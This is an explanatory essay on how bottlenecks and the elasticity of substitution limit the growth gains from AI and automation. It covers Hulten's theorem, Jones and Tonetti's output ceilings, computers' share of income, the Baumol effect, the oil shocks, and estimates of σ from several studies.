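Jones also finds that the damping is weaker than the comparison with a chain and its weakest link suggests. Suppose production needs ten inputs in fixed proportions, and the industry making one of them becomes half as productive. The supply of complete sets of inputs falls by 50% if every industry keeps the same workers and capital, but by only 9% if workers and capital can move to the weak industry. In the model's main comparison between a rich and a poor country, intermediate goods multiply the income gap by 5.5 when σ between inputs is 1, and by 6.8 when σ is close to zero. Jones had no good estimate of σ,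 but the result doesn't depend on it very much.

### Where the theorem can go wrong

Hulten's theorem holds labour and capital fixed, but a more productive economy usually saves and invests more, so the theorem's answer is too low in the long run. Hulten had estimated that productivity growth directly explained 34% of American output growth from 1948 to 1966, and 64% after including the extra capital it made possible. Jones's multiplier rises from 2 to 3 when capital can adjust. Losses can also be larger when capital adjusts. Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg estimate that a trade war could lower American consumption by 2.6% in the long run, compared with 0.6% if capital stayed the same.

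The theorem is also a first-order result, so it is accurate only for small changes. Large changes alter the Domar weights unless σ is exactly 1 everywhere, in which case the formula works for changes of any size. When σ is below 1, an industry's share of spending falls as its product gets cheaper, so the theorem overstates large gains and understates large losses. When σ is above 1, these errors are reversed.

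Losing 80% of electricity would leave hardly any economy, even though electricity is only 4% of it. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi quote the economist Lawrence Summers's joke that some of his colleagues would conclude from that share that output would fall by no more than about 3%. Baqaee gives the less extreme example of oil. Global oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, as supply fell and buyers struggled to find alternatives. A further small loss of oil was then about four times as damaging as it would have been in 1972.

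The theorem can fail even for a small change if output has a kink. In the bakery with ten fixed stations, icing cakes 1% more slowly reduces output by 1%, but icing them 1% faster adds nothing, so no single weight is correct for both changes.

When markets are inefficient, the true effect can be larger or smaller than the theorem predicts. Suppose the bakery has little competition. It sells its bread for $100, spends $40 on flour and $40 on its own labour and capital, and keeps the other $20 as extra profit. Flour is half of the bakery's costs, so 1% more flour makes about 0.5% more bread. But the mill's sales are 40% of GDP, so the theorem predicts only 0.4%.

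Moving workers also matters when markets are inefficient. Firms that charge well above cost produce too little, so an extra worker is worth more there than elsewhere. An improvement therefore adds more than the theorem predicts if it draws workers into those firms, and less if it pushes them out. In an essay for EconomicDynamics (2021), Baqaee reports that better allocation of resources between firms accounted for about half of American TFP growth from 1997 to 2014, largely because firms with high markups grew. The estimate depends on how one measures markups, which is difficult.

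The usual version of the theorem assumes a fixed set of goods and firms. A product that nobody sells yet has a Domar weight of zero, so the formula gives no value to its invention. Baqaee's essay shows that the theorem can still hold when new products appear, but only if the market introduces them efficiently, and there is no general reason to expect that.

Belgian tax records suggest that the omission matters. Manufacturers' unit costs fell by around 0.3% when they gained 1% more suppliers, and rose by about as much when they lost 1%. Under perfect competition, their costs wouldn't have changed. Baqaee and his colleagues estimate that turnover among suppliers could plausibly account for about half of Belgium's productivity growth from 2002 to 2018. Belgian firms added more suppliers than they dropped, so ignoring turnover would make the predicted gain too low. In an economy where firms were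 losing suppliers, it would make the prediction too high.

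## What is the most that output can gain when one task becomes free?

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small improvements, whatever the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The effect of large improvements depends heavily on σ. To show this, economists calculate how much output would rise if one task became free and unlimited while the technology for everything else stayed the same. This increase is the most that an AI limited to that task could directly add to output, however good it became.

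### A formula for combining tasks

Most of these calculations use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, in which σ stays the same however plentiful a task becomes. With two tasks, it is

Y = (α₁Y₁^r + α₂Y₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task done, and α₁ and α₂ are weights for each task's importance. Each further task adds another term to the sum.

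When σ is below 1, r is negative, so a task that becomes more plentiful contributes a smaller term. Because 1/r is negative too, a smaller sum means more output. If one task becomes unlimited, its term falls to zero, but the other task's term remains, so the sum stays above zero and output stays finite.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, which makes r equal to −1:

Y = 1 / (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂)

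*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a job that depends equally on technology and human skill. Both start at 10, and so does output. If the technology becomes twice as good, output rises to 13.3. By the same formula, technology ten times as good would raise output to 18.2, and no improvement in the technology alone could raise it above 20.

If σ were 5 instead, twice as much technology would raise output to 14.8, which is close to 13.3. But ten times as much would raise it to 51, compared with 18.2. Two people who agree about what AI has done so far may therefore still expect very different results from much better AI, because they disagree about σ.

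### If everyone stays in the same job

Jones and Tonetti's calculation divides all tasks into two groups, one that becomes free and one that doesn't change. It holds the amount of work done in the second group fixed, so people who used to do the free tasks don't move to the others.

When σ is 0.5, as before, output is 1 divided by the sum α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂. Under competition, which Hulten's proof also assumes, a task's cost share, s, reflects how much output depends on it, and here s equals the share of the sum that comes from the task's term. When the task becomes free, its term disappears and the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its former size, so output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

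For other values of σ, the sum still shrinks to 1 − s of its former size, but output responds to it more or less strongly. The general result is that output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

For a task with a small cost share s, the percentage gain in output is roughly s times σ/(1 − σ). That is about a third of the cost share at σ = 0.25, the full cost share at σ = 0.5, and three times the cost share at σ = 0.75.

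With σ at 0.5, the formula gives the 2% gain that Jones and Tonetti calculate for unlimited software. At their preferred value of 0.3, the gain is only 0.9%. They base software's cost share on the publishing industry that includes it, which was just under 1.7% of GDP in 2021. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, repeats the 2% gain without a value for σ, as do the slides Jones presented that May.

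Their other example is cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Workers receive about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. If AI supplied unlimited cognitive work, GDP would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3 (they report 18%), by 50% at σ = 0.5 and by 238% at σ = 0.75.

According to Conversable Economist, cognitive labour makes up half of the economy's inputs in Jones's summer 2026 article, but replacing all of it still raises GDP by 19%. With that share, the formula gives a gain of 35% if σ is 0.3 and 19% if σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports a σ of 0.2 from the July version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. The larger share and the lower σ almost exactly cancel out, so the same headline figure can rest on quite different assumptions, neither of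 which is easy to check.

Jones has been on leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic since 30 June 2026. The company approached him when the article was already in proof, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation.

### If the freed workers move

Holding the other tasks fixed is a strong assumption when a third of the economy's spending has become unnecessary, because it means that the accountants, programmers and lawyers in the example never take another job. The opposite extreme is an economy with a single input that can move freely between all tasks. Jones and Tonetti don't report this case for software or cognitive work, so the derivation and figures below extend their calculation and are not published estimates.

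With one mobile input, a task's cost share is also the fraction of the input that it uses. When the task becomes free, that fraction moves to the remaining tasks, each of which gets 1/(1 − s) times as much of the input as before. If icing takes a tenth of all working time, for example, every other task gets 11% more time. Doing 11% more of every remaining task raises output by 11%, on top of the gain in the previous formula. Multiplying the two gains gives

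(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

The exponent 1/(1 − σ) also appears in an appendix to Jones and Tonetti's paper, where workers concentrate on fewer tasks as machines take over the rest.

The table compares the two ceilings.

| Work that becomes free | Do the freed resources move? | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | No | 0% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
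| Software (2% of GDP) | Yes | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | No | 0% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work (one-third of GDP) | Yes | 50% | 78% | 125% | 406% |

At σ = 0.3, letting resources move raises the gain from cognitive work from 19% to 78%. Without any movement, σ would have to be about 0.59 to give the same 78% gain. Assuming that people can change jobs therefore raises the gain as much as nearly doubling σ does, although σ gets far more attention.

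Moving workers out of the free task matters most when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. More of the free task is then nearly useless on its own, so most of the benefit comes from the workers released. For a small task, moving workers multiplies the gain by about 1/σ, or 3.3 when σ is 0.3. In the bakery with ten stations, where σ was zero, the move accounted for the whole 11% gain.

The table also shows that software adds 2% if σ is 0.5 and nothing moves, or if σ is zero and everything moves. Someone who quotes the 2% figure could be assuming either.

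Jones's slides say that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. If all 20 links cost the same and σ is 0.3, output would rise to 2.3 times its old level with inputs fixed in each link, but to 15 times, a much larger gain, if inputs could move freely between links.

At σ = 0.3, doubling output requires the free tasks to make up 80% of costs if resources can't move between tasks, but only 38% if they can move freely. Multiplying output by ten requires 99.5% and 80% respectively. The claim that AI must do nearly everything before output rises much therefore looks far stronger if people can't change jobs.

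Neither extreme is realistic. Some accountants could retrain as electricians, but freeing accountants doesn't create more warehouses or lorries. Suppose the freed workers double the labour in the tasks that people still do, while buildings and machines, which account for the remaining third of GDP, stay the same. At σ = 0.3, output then rises by 48%, roughly halfway between the two ceilings. Soon after a sudden improvement, the gain would probably be closer to 19%, because retraining takes time.

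Capital can shift towards bottlenecks too. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models machines that get better at a task as they collect data about it. When tasks are hard to substitute, firms put a disproportionate amount of capital into the tasks with the least data, where machines are worst. This partly makes up for the machines' uneven abilities. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that estimates of the ceiling on output gains are too low if they hold the supply of every other task fixed.

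### Why each further improvement adds less

No task becomes completely free, so it helps to know how quickly the gains approach the ceiling. Suppose again that a single input can move between tasks, and that one task becomes g times as productive. Its price falls to 1/g of what it was, relative to the others. Buyers respond by using g^σ times as much of it relative to everything else, so their relative spending on it changes by a factor of g^σ/g, or g^(σ−1). Output rises by a factor of

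[(1 − s) + s × g^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

The task's new cost share is the second term in the square brackets divided by the whole bracketed expression. The results below are for a task that starts at 10% of costs, with σ at 0.3.

| Improvement in the task | Total gain in output | Gain since the previous row | Task's share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 10% |
| 10 times | 12.7% | 12.7% | 2.2% |
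| 100 times | 15.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 times | 16.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Free | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0% |

The first tenfold improvement brings more than three-quarters of the possible gain. People use twice as much of the task relative to everything else, but it costs a tenth as much, so they spend a fifth as much on it. Its share of costs falls from 10% to about 2%. Because the second tenfold improvement applies to this smaller share, it adds only about a fifth as much as the first.

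A forecaster who kept the original 10% share throughout would predict a 26% gain from each tenfold improvement, or about 100% after three, while the correct figure in this example is 16%.

When σ is zero, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law therefore already assumes that freed time goes to the other steps, but it keeps the steps in fixed proportions. For a task with a 10% share, output can then gain at most 11%, compared with 16% at σ = 0.3. The gain is larger at σ = 0.3 because people use relatively more of the step that got faster, for example by putting more elaborate icing on each cake.

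### When σ is 1 or more

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. If no resources move between tasks, unlimited cognitive work would raise output 38-fold with σ at 0.9, compared with 3.4-fold at 0.75. At exactly 1, there is no ceiling. A task's share of costs stays the same however cheap it gets, and output rises by a factor of g^s, so each tenfold improvement raises output by the same percentage. Resources don't need to move between tasks, because the cheaper task still uses the same share of them.

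Jones and Tonetti take this as a reason to think σ is below 1. If σ were 1, making any single task infinitely productive would make output infinite, which seems absurd for software or icing.

The argument is less decisive than it looks. At σ = 1, software with a 2% share would have to become about a quadrillion times as productive to double GDP, so the infinite gain in the limit is a poor guide to any improvement that anyone will see. Because an infinite gain is absurd, σ must fall below 1 eventually, when a task becomes extremely plentiful. But σ could still be 1 or higher for the next tenfold improvement, since the constant σ in the CES function is only an assumption. Settling that requires evidence about how spending responds to price changes.

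For a task as large as cognitive work, the difference would appear much sooner. If cognitive work started at a third of costs and became a thousand times as productive, output would rise tenfold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by only 77%, even with full movement between tasks.

When σ is above 1, the improving task's share of costs grows as the task gets cheaper. Suppose a task has a 10% share, σ is 2 and the input moves freely between tasks. A tenfold improvement then raises output by 90% and the task's share to 53%. A hundredfold improvement raises output to 10.9 times its old level and the share to 92%. People replace most of what they used to buy with the cheap product, and output ends up growing almost as fast as the technology improves. None of the other tasks is a bottleneck, because people can do without them.

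### What these calculations leave out

Both ceilings hold today's tasks and cost shares fixed. The 2% figure for software covers only the work that software does now. If cheaper software also took over work that people do, s would have to include that work.

**New goods.** Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed set of tasks, each of which people have always done in some form. New inventions appear as new procedures for old tasks. The set is fixed partly for convenience, because adding a task can easily reduce output when every task is essential. They also tried a version in which new kinds of goods require new tasks. That version was much more complicated, and many of the predictions stayed the same. But the ceilings leave out new products, as the usual version of Hulten's theorem does.

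**Investment.** Like Hulten's theorem, the ceilings hold capital fixed, whereas Jones and Tonetti's growth simulations assume that investment is always 20% of GDP. If capital eventually grows in proportion to output, the gain in the cognitive example at σ = 0.3 rises from 19% to 35% when nobody changes jobs, and from 48% to about 170% when the freed workers take other jobs. These figures again extend the published calculation, and they assume that nothing else, such as land or energy, runs short. Even so, they suggest that the long-run gain could be well above 19%.

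If AI speeds up the invention of better machines, it can improve the tasks that are held fixed in calculating the ceilings. A drug designed by AI still needs a clinical trial, but researchers might also find ways to run trials faster. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their simulations but not in the ceilings.

Bayesian Investor's more basic objection is that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. He expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade, after which the remaining tasks would no longer have to wait for people. Then s would approach 1 and the ceilings would become extremely high. But he also expects other weak links after 2030, such as energy. If energy is hard to replace, a low σ would limit output just as it does when labour is scarce, so his objection seems to change the bottleneck more than remove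 it.

The ceilings can also be too high. They leave out the cost of running, checking and adopting the technology that does the free task, but AI uses chips and electricity, and firms have to reorganise around it. The ceilings also don't measure how much better off people would be. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that when people compare two possible futures, they should often prefer the one in which GDP grew more slowly. Conversable Economist suggests that if AI-based research gave the average person decades of extra healthy life, that benefit could matter more than the effect on growth.

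## What happened to output when computers and other machines improved enormously?

The most that a cheaper task can add to output depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and on whether freed resources move to other tasks. Both are hard to observe. Computers are a good test because few technologies have improved as much and businesses have had about 50 years to use them. If σ is below 1, computers' share of income should have shrunk as they got cheaper, and output should have risen far less than computing power.

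### The income that computers earn

A computer chip has about 50 million times as many transistors today as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti. In the journal version of *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones gives a figure of 100 million for a desktop computer and points out that nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

Jones and Tonetti also looked at the share of American private business income that computers earn for their owners. This share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Businesses use vastly more computing power than in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown, as σ below 1 predicts.

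Computers' share fell, which fits the theory, but the fall from 4.3% to 3.0% is surprisingly small. Suppose computing became 1,000 times cheaper relative to everything else after 2000, which would take about 20 years under Moore's law. If σ were 0.3 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have dropped to about 0.04%. For the share to fall only to 3.0%, σ would have to be about 0.95. Even if computing had become only ten times cheaper, σ would have to be about 0.84.

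One possible explanation is that σ is close to 1, in which case bottlenecks limit the effect of computers much less than Jones and Tonetti think. The other is that σ is low but businesses kept finding new tasks for computers, which raised computers' share of income while falling prices reduced it. Jones and Tonetti's model allows for such new uses. They cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for how readily capital and labour replace each other, and argue that σ between tasks must be lower still. If they are right, new uses are the better explanation, but we can't tell from the income share of computers alone.

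### The productivity revival

In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The discrepancy puzzled economists for nearly ten years, until the gains appeared in the data in the mid-1990s, as 梁 (2026) recounts in *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese essay on AI and growth. The faster growth in American output per hour lasted until 2004.

Economists estimate how much computers add to growth by multiplying computers' share of income by the growth in computing equipment per hour worked. With a 4% share, equipment that grows by 20% a year adds 0.8 percentage points to annual growth. If the share then falls to 3% and growth in equipment to 10%, the contribution drops to 0.3 points. These growth rates are illustrative, but they show how computers could keep improving while adding less to growth.

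Computer makers also contribute to growth through their own productivity. In Jones and Tonetti's data, total factor productivity (TFP) in American computer and electronics manufacturing grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017. If the industry produced 2% of business value added, that would have added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to TFP growth across the business sector.

The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, later joined by David Byrne, made detailed calculations of this kind. They attributed much of the revival to information technology, and much of the slowdown after 2004 to its smaller contribution.

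*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern for the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until nearly everyone had one.

Output per hour ends up about 16% higher after ten years of growth at 2.8%, the rate during the revival, than after ten years at the 1.3% that followed. Computers account for only part of this difference, but their effect was large enough to see in national statistics when they could do only a small part of what people did. This is evidence against the strictest version of the claim about AI, that a technology has to do nearly everything before output responds. It is little evidence against the version about explosive growth, because productivity grew by less than 3% a year even at the height of the revival, and the figures cover only one country.

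### The Baumol effect

When productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, the slow ones tend to take a growing share of spending. Economists call this the Baumol effect or Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods and half on schooling. Productivity grows by 4% a year in factories and not at all in schools, so TFP for the whole economy grows by 2% a year at first. After 50 years, factories are seven times as productive. If σ is 0.5 and workers can change jobs freely, factory goods account for only 27% of spending, and overall TFP grows by 1.1% a year. Growth slows even though factories are still improving by 4% a year, because that gain applies to a smaller part of the economy.

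Baqaee and Farhi measured how much the shift towards slowly improving industries slowed American growth between 1948 and 2014. They added up each industry's TFP growth twice, first with Domar weights updated every year and then with the weights fixed at their 1948 values. Cumulative TFP growth was 68% with the updated weights and would have been 87% with the 1948 weights. The shift therefore reduced cumulative growth by 19 percentage points, which they round to 20 in the abstract of the published version (2019).

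That drag is a little over a fifth of the growth that the 1948 weights would have produced, or very roughly 0.2 percentage points a year. It is noticeable, but much weaker than the drag in the factory example.

The estimate doesn't depend on a value for σ, because Baqaee and Farhi used the actual shifts in spending. For the same reason, it can't show that complementarity caused all of those shifts. People may spend more on health care and restaurants because they are richer. The comparison also assumes that each industry would have improved at the same rate if spending had stayed where it was in 1948.

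### Why losses hurt more than gains help

When people can't easily replace a product, its share of spending falls as it gets cheaper and rises as it becomes scarce. Complementarity therefore shrinks the effect of gains on total output and enlarges the effect of losses.

The oil crises of the 1970s are Baqaee and Farhi's main example of a loss. The price of crude oil rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and peaked at $37 in 1980. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, restricted supply, and the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran then disrupted it further. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 world oil production was 13% below its trend.

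Oil's Domar weight was 1.8% in 1972, so Hulten's theorem implies a loss of world output of 13% of 1.8%, or 0.23%. But the weight had reached 7.6% by 1979, so Baqaee and Farhi used the average of the two, 4.7%, which gives a loss of 0.61%.

The 13% figure is debatable because nobody can observe what production would have been without the crises. However, using the averaged weight multiplies the estimated damage by 2.6 whatever the size of the shortfall. The calculation leaves out any fall in investment or employment that followed, so the full damage was probably larger.

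An industry's size is a poor guide to how much a large fall in its productivity would harm the economy. In Baqaee and Farhi's model of 88 American industries, oil and gas has about the same sales as retail trade (excluding cars), but a large fall in productivity does much more damage in oil and gas. Nearly every other industry uses oil, and moving more workers into oil production would replace little of the lost supply.

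Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites an example from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which a set of tasks accounts for 1% of GDP. Output rises by less than 1% if these tasks become ten times as productive, but it immediately falls by 68% if they become a tenth as productive.

The CES formula gives the same 68% when σ is 0.2 and no resources move between tasks. The table shows the results for other values of σ, and for an economy with a single input that can move freely.

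| σ | Ten times as productive, nothing moves | Ten times as productive, free movement | A tenth as productive, nothing moves | A tenth as productive, free movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.3% | +1.1% | −68% | −6.3% |
| 0.3 | +0.4% | +1.2% | −39% | −5.5% |
| 0.5 | +0.9% | +1.4% | −8.3% | −4.2% |
| 1 | +2.3% | +2.3% | −2.3% | −2.3% |

In the case with the 68% loss, the failing task goes from 1% of costs to 99% because it limits everything else in the economy. If workers and equipment can move into the task, the loss shrinks to about 6%. The severity of a failure therefore depends largely on how long people have to respond.

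Neely gives the example of a new router at a radio facility in Arkansas that flooded the American aviation network with data in November 2026 and led to a nationwide halt to flights. Nobody can build a second network in an afternoon, so a sudden failure like this is closer to the case where no resources move.

The damage from losing a technology is therefore a poor guide to the benefit of improving it. A week without computers would be disastrous for most businesses, but they might gain little from computers twice as fast. Jones suggests that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. For example, someone using AI to hack the financial system only has to break one link.

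### Improving machines or automating more tasks?

American growth hasn't faded, even though the Baumol effect should gradually slow it by shrinking the cost share of the activities that improve fastest. Jones and Tonetti argue that growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks. As the older automated tasks became a smaller share of costs, newly automated ones replaced them.

In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine at the moment when the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The change saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The benefit comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. TFP growth is therefore

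b + k × (m − p)

where m is how fast machines improve at their tasks, p is how fast people improve at theirs, and k is the share of income that goes to capital. The baseline, b, combines p with every other source of TFP growth, such as better-quality products.

TFP in American private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and k averaged 0.35. To find b, Jones and Tonetti started from a measure of how productive labour is, based on output per worker and labour's share of income. This measure grew by 2.3% a year. Some of that growth came from automation rather than from people getting better at anything. As machines take over tasks, the same number of workers can concentrate on fewer of them, which makes labour more productive when σ is below 1.

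Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At σ = 0.3, the resulting concentration of labour adds 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4 percentage points a year. This slightly exceeds the 2.3%, so b is about −0.1. Machines must then have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce TFP growth of 1.2%.

The calculation assumes that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks that people kept. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, are often easy for machines, while walking and seeing are easy for people but hard for machines. If they are right, 3.6 points is the smallest lead for machines that fits the data.

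They then asked what would have happened if machines and people had improved just as quickly but machines had never taken over another task after 1950. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell from 35% almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%. Machines would have kept improving, but at tasks that cost next to nothing. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. (This figure has no connection with the 87% in Baqaee and Farhi's calculation.)

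For individual industries other than agriculture, the data start in 1987, so the comparison stops automation in that year.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Actual TFP growth a year | Machines' lead over people, in points a year (at least) | Share of TFP growth lost (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers and electronics | 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 | 20% |
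| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 | 50% |
| Publishing, including software | 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 | 50% |

The losses are smaller in most industries partly because they have had less time to build up. But agriculture lost only 28% over about the same period as private business, and the computer industry lost only 20%, although its machines improved fastest. In computers, the baseline could account for up to 9 of the 12.8 percentage points of annual growth. The finding that growth came mainly from automating more tasks therefore holds for the economy as a whole but not for every industry.

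By Jones and Tonetti's measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over nearly half of these tasks in that time, with no lasting rise in the growth rate.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The result depends heavily on the share of tasks that machines have taken over, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to estimate it from the historical literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimated what fraction of each was automated at intervals of about a decade. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

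The published instructions could probably be refined. The ones for motor vehicles tell the model to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, presumably because somebody adapted them from the instructions for agriculture. They also exclude tasks that didn't exist in 1950.

If the true rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines in private business would have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6. The baseline would be about 1.1%, and machines' faster improvement might explain as little as 0.04 points of the 1.2% growth in TFP. In software, the estimate would imply that machines improved more slowly than people. Jones and Tonetti don't report how much growth would have been lost in these cases.

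Automation's contribution is plausibly overestimated. TFP already excludes the effect of more education, and Jones and Tonetti argue that today's graduates, without a computer, are probably not much better at inverting matrices than those of 1950. But the baseline also includes new products and better management. If the baseline is zero or less, 73 years of these improvements either added almost nothing or only offset losses elsewhere, such as those from capital and workers ending up in the wrong places.

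The results also depend on σ. With σ at 0.1, machines' lead is 2.2 points and at least 57% of TFP growth disappears when automation stops. With σ at 0.5, the lead is 6.2 points and the loss is 134%, so TFP would have fallen. A higher σ increases the share of growth attributed to automation because the calculation then attributes more of labour's productivity growth to workers concentrating on fewer tasks.

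The headline numbers have already changed with the choice of σ. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used σ = 0.5 and reported a lead of at least 5 points and the 134% loss. The 3.6 points and 87% come from the March version, where they warn on the title page that the numbers may change. By July, σ was 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor. With the other March inputs unchanged, the lead would be between 2.2 and 3.6 points and the loss between 57% and 87%. Jones and Tonetti issued another version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026.

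Bayesian Investor also objects that the data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show whether AI has broken the old pattern. This objection is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating the trend, but it doesn't affect the account of the past.

Some of the evidence for that account doesn't depend on ChatGPT. If σ is below 1 and machines improve faster than people, capital's share of income should fall unless something offsets it. In private business, capital's share instead rose from 35% in 1950 to 42% in 2023. The spread of machines to new tasks is a natural explanation for the rise, and would also explain why computers' share of income fell so little. But neither share is precise enough evidence to confirm that automating new tasks produced 87% of growth rather than, say, half of it.

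## How rigid are bottlenecks, and how long do they last?

Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on σ, which describes how readily tasks can replace one another, but nobody has directly measured σ across a whole economy. Economists have instead measured how readily firms replace workers with machines, or one purchased input with another. Their estimates cover periods from a few months to decades, and vary greatly with the length of the period.

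### Machines and workers

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is the percentage by which firms raise their capital per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average of 0.9.

They argue that this average is much too high. The least precise estimates in these studies tend to be the largest, although an estimate's size should be unrelated to its margin of error. This pattern suggests that researchers and journals favoured large, statistically significant results. Correcting for this bias lowers the average to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries, and that use the cost of capital as well as wages, lowers it to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.6.

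Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, compared American factories in places with different wages. Wages may be high because local factories have better technology, so they also used differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. The elasticity within a factory was between 0.3 and 0.5. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.5 to 0.7, because higher wages also help highly mechanised factories to take customers from the others. In the simplest version of their model,

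elasticity for the whole industry = (1 − χ) × elasticity within a factory + χ × elasticity of demand

The elasticity of demand measures how readily customers switch between factories. χ measures how much factories differ in their mix of capital and labour, from 0 if they all use the same mix to 1 if each uses only capital or only labour. If χ is 0.1, the elasticity within a factory is 0.4 and the elasticity of demand is 3, the industry's elasticity is 0.66.

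Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, gets about 0.5 from data on 61 American industries. He explains that the number is hard to estimate because firms that buy more machines when wages rise may be responding to the higher wages or to improvements in the machines. Prices and quantities alone can't distinguish the two, so every estimate needs a further assumption, and Young calls his own assumption "heroic".

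Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution are below 1, but Jerbashian finds one above 1 after separating information technology and intellectual property from other capital. AI belongs to those two kinds of capital, so the low estimates may not apply to it.

### Are these upper limits for tasks?

Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms rely more on tasks that machines already do, and σ determines how much more. Firms also give machines some tasks that people used to do. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so σ should be lower.

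This reasoning assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task, so that one or the other does all of it. Under that assumption, χ is 1 in Oberfield and Raval's formula (with tasks in place of factories), so the elasticity between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks.

But many tasks need both capital and labour. A delivery takes a driver and a van, and a second van doesn't help a driver who already has one. If the elasticity between capital and labour within each task is 0.2, χ is 0.1 and the elasticity between tasks is 2, the formula gives an elasticity of 0.38 for the whole economy. This looks like strong complementarity even though tasks can easily substitute for one another. The estimates for capital and labour are therefore upper limits only if few tasks combine the two.

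Coey objects to the same assumption from the opposite direction. If people do the bottleneck tasks with AI, better AI could speed up their work without replacing them.

### Inputs from different industries

Evidence on purchased inputs avoids this problem because it compares one product with another. *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) uses yearly American data from 1997 to 2013. When timber became more expensive relative to furniture makers' other materials, their spending on it rose nearly in proportion, so they bought almost as much timber as before. Across 30 industries, the elasticity of substitution between inputs from different suppliers was close to zero, and Atalay uses 0.1. The elasticity between purchased inputs as a whole and a firm's own labour and capital was 0.8 to 0.9, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out 1.

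Industries differ, and Gosselin finds that a single estimate for all industries is lower than the estimate for the median industry. A year is also very little time to redesign a product such as a chair.

India's tariff cuts in the early 1990s permanently changed the relative prices of materials, which makes it possible to measure long-run substitution. Peter and Ruane (2026), in *Intermediate Input Substitutability*, found that over the long run Indian factories substituted between eight broad categories of materials with an elasticity well above 1. Over shorter periods, or when price changes were temporary, the elasticity was much lower. This is probably the best evidence that bottlenecks which look rigid in yearly data can disappear.

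Some inputs remain hard to substitute for each other even in the long run. *The Aggregate Importance of Intermediate Input Substitutability* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, found a long-run elasticity below 1 between energy, materials and services. A clothing factory might switch from cotton to polyester, but neither can replace the electricity that runs its sewing machines. Designing a building and wiring it seem similarly hard to substitute for each other, so σ between cognitive and physical work is plausibly below 1 even after decades.

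### Sudden losses of supply

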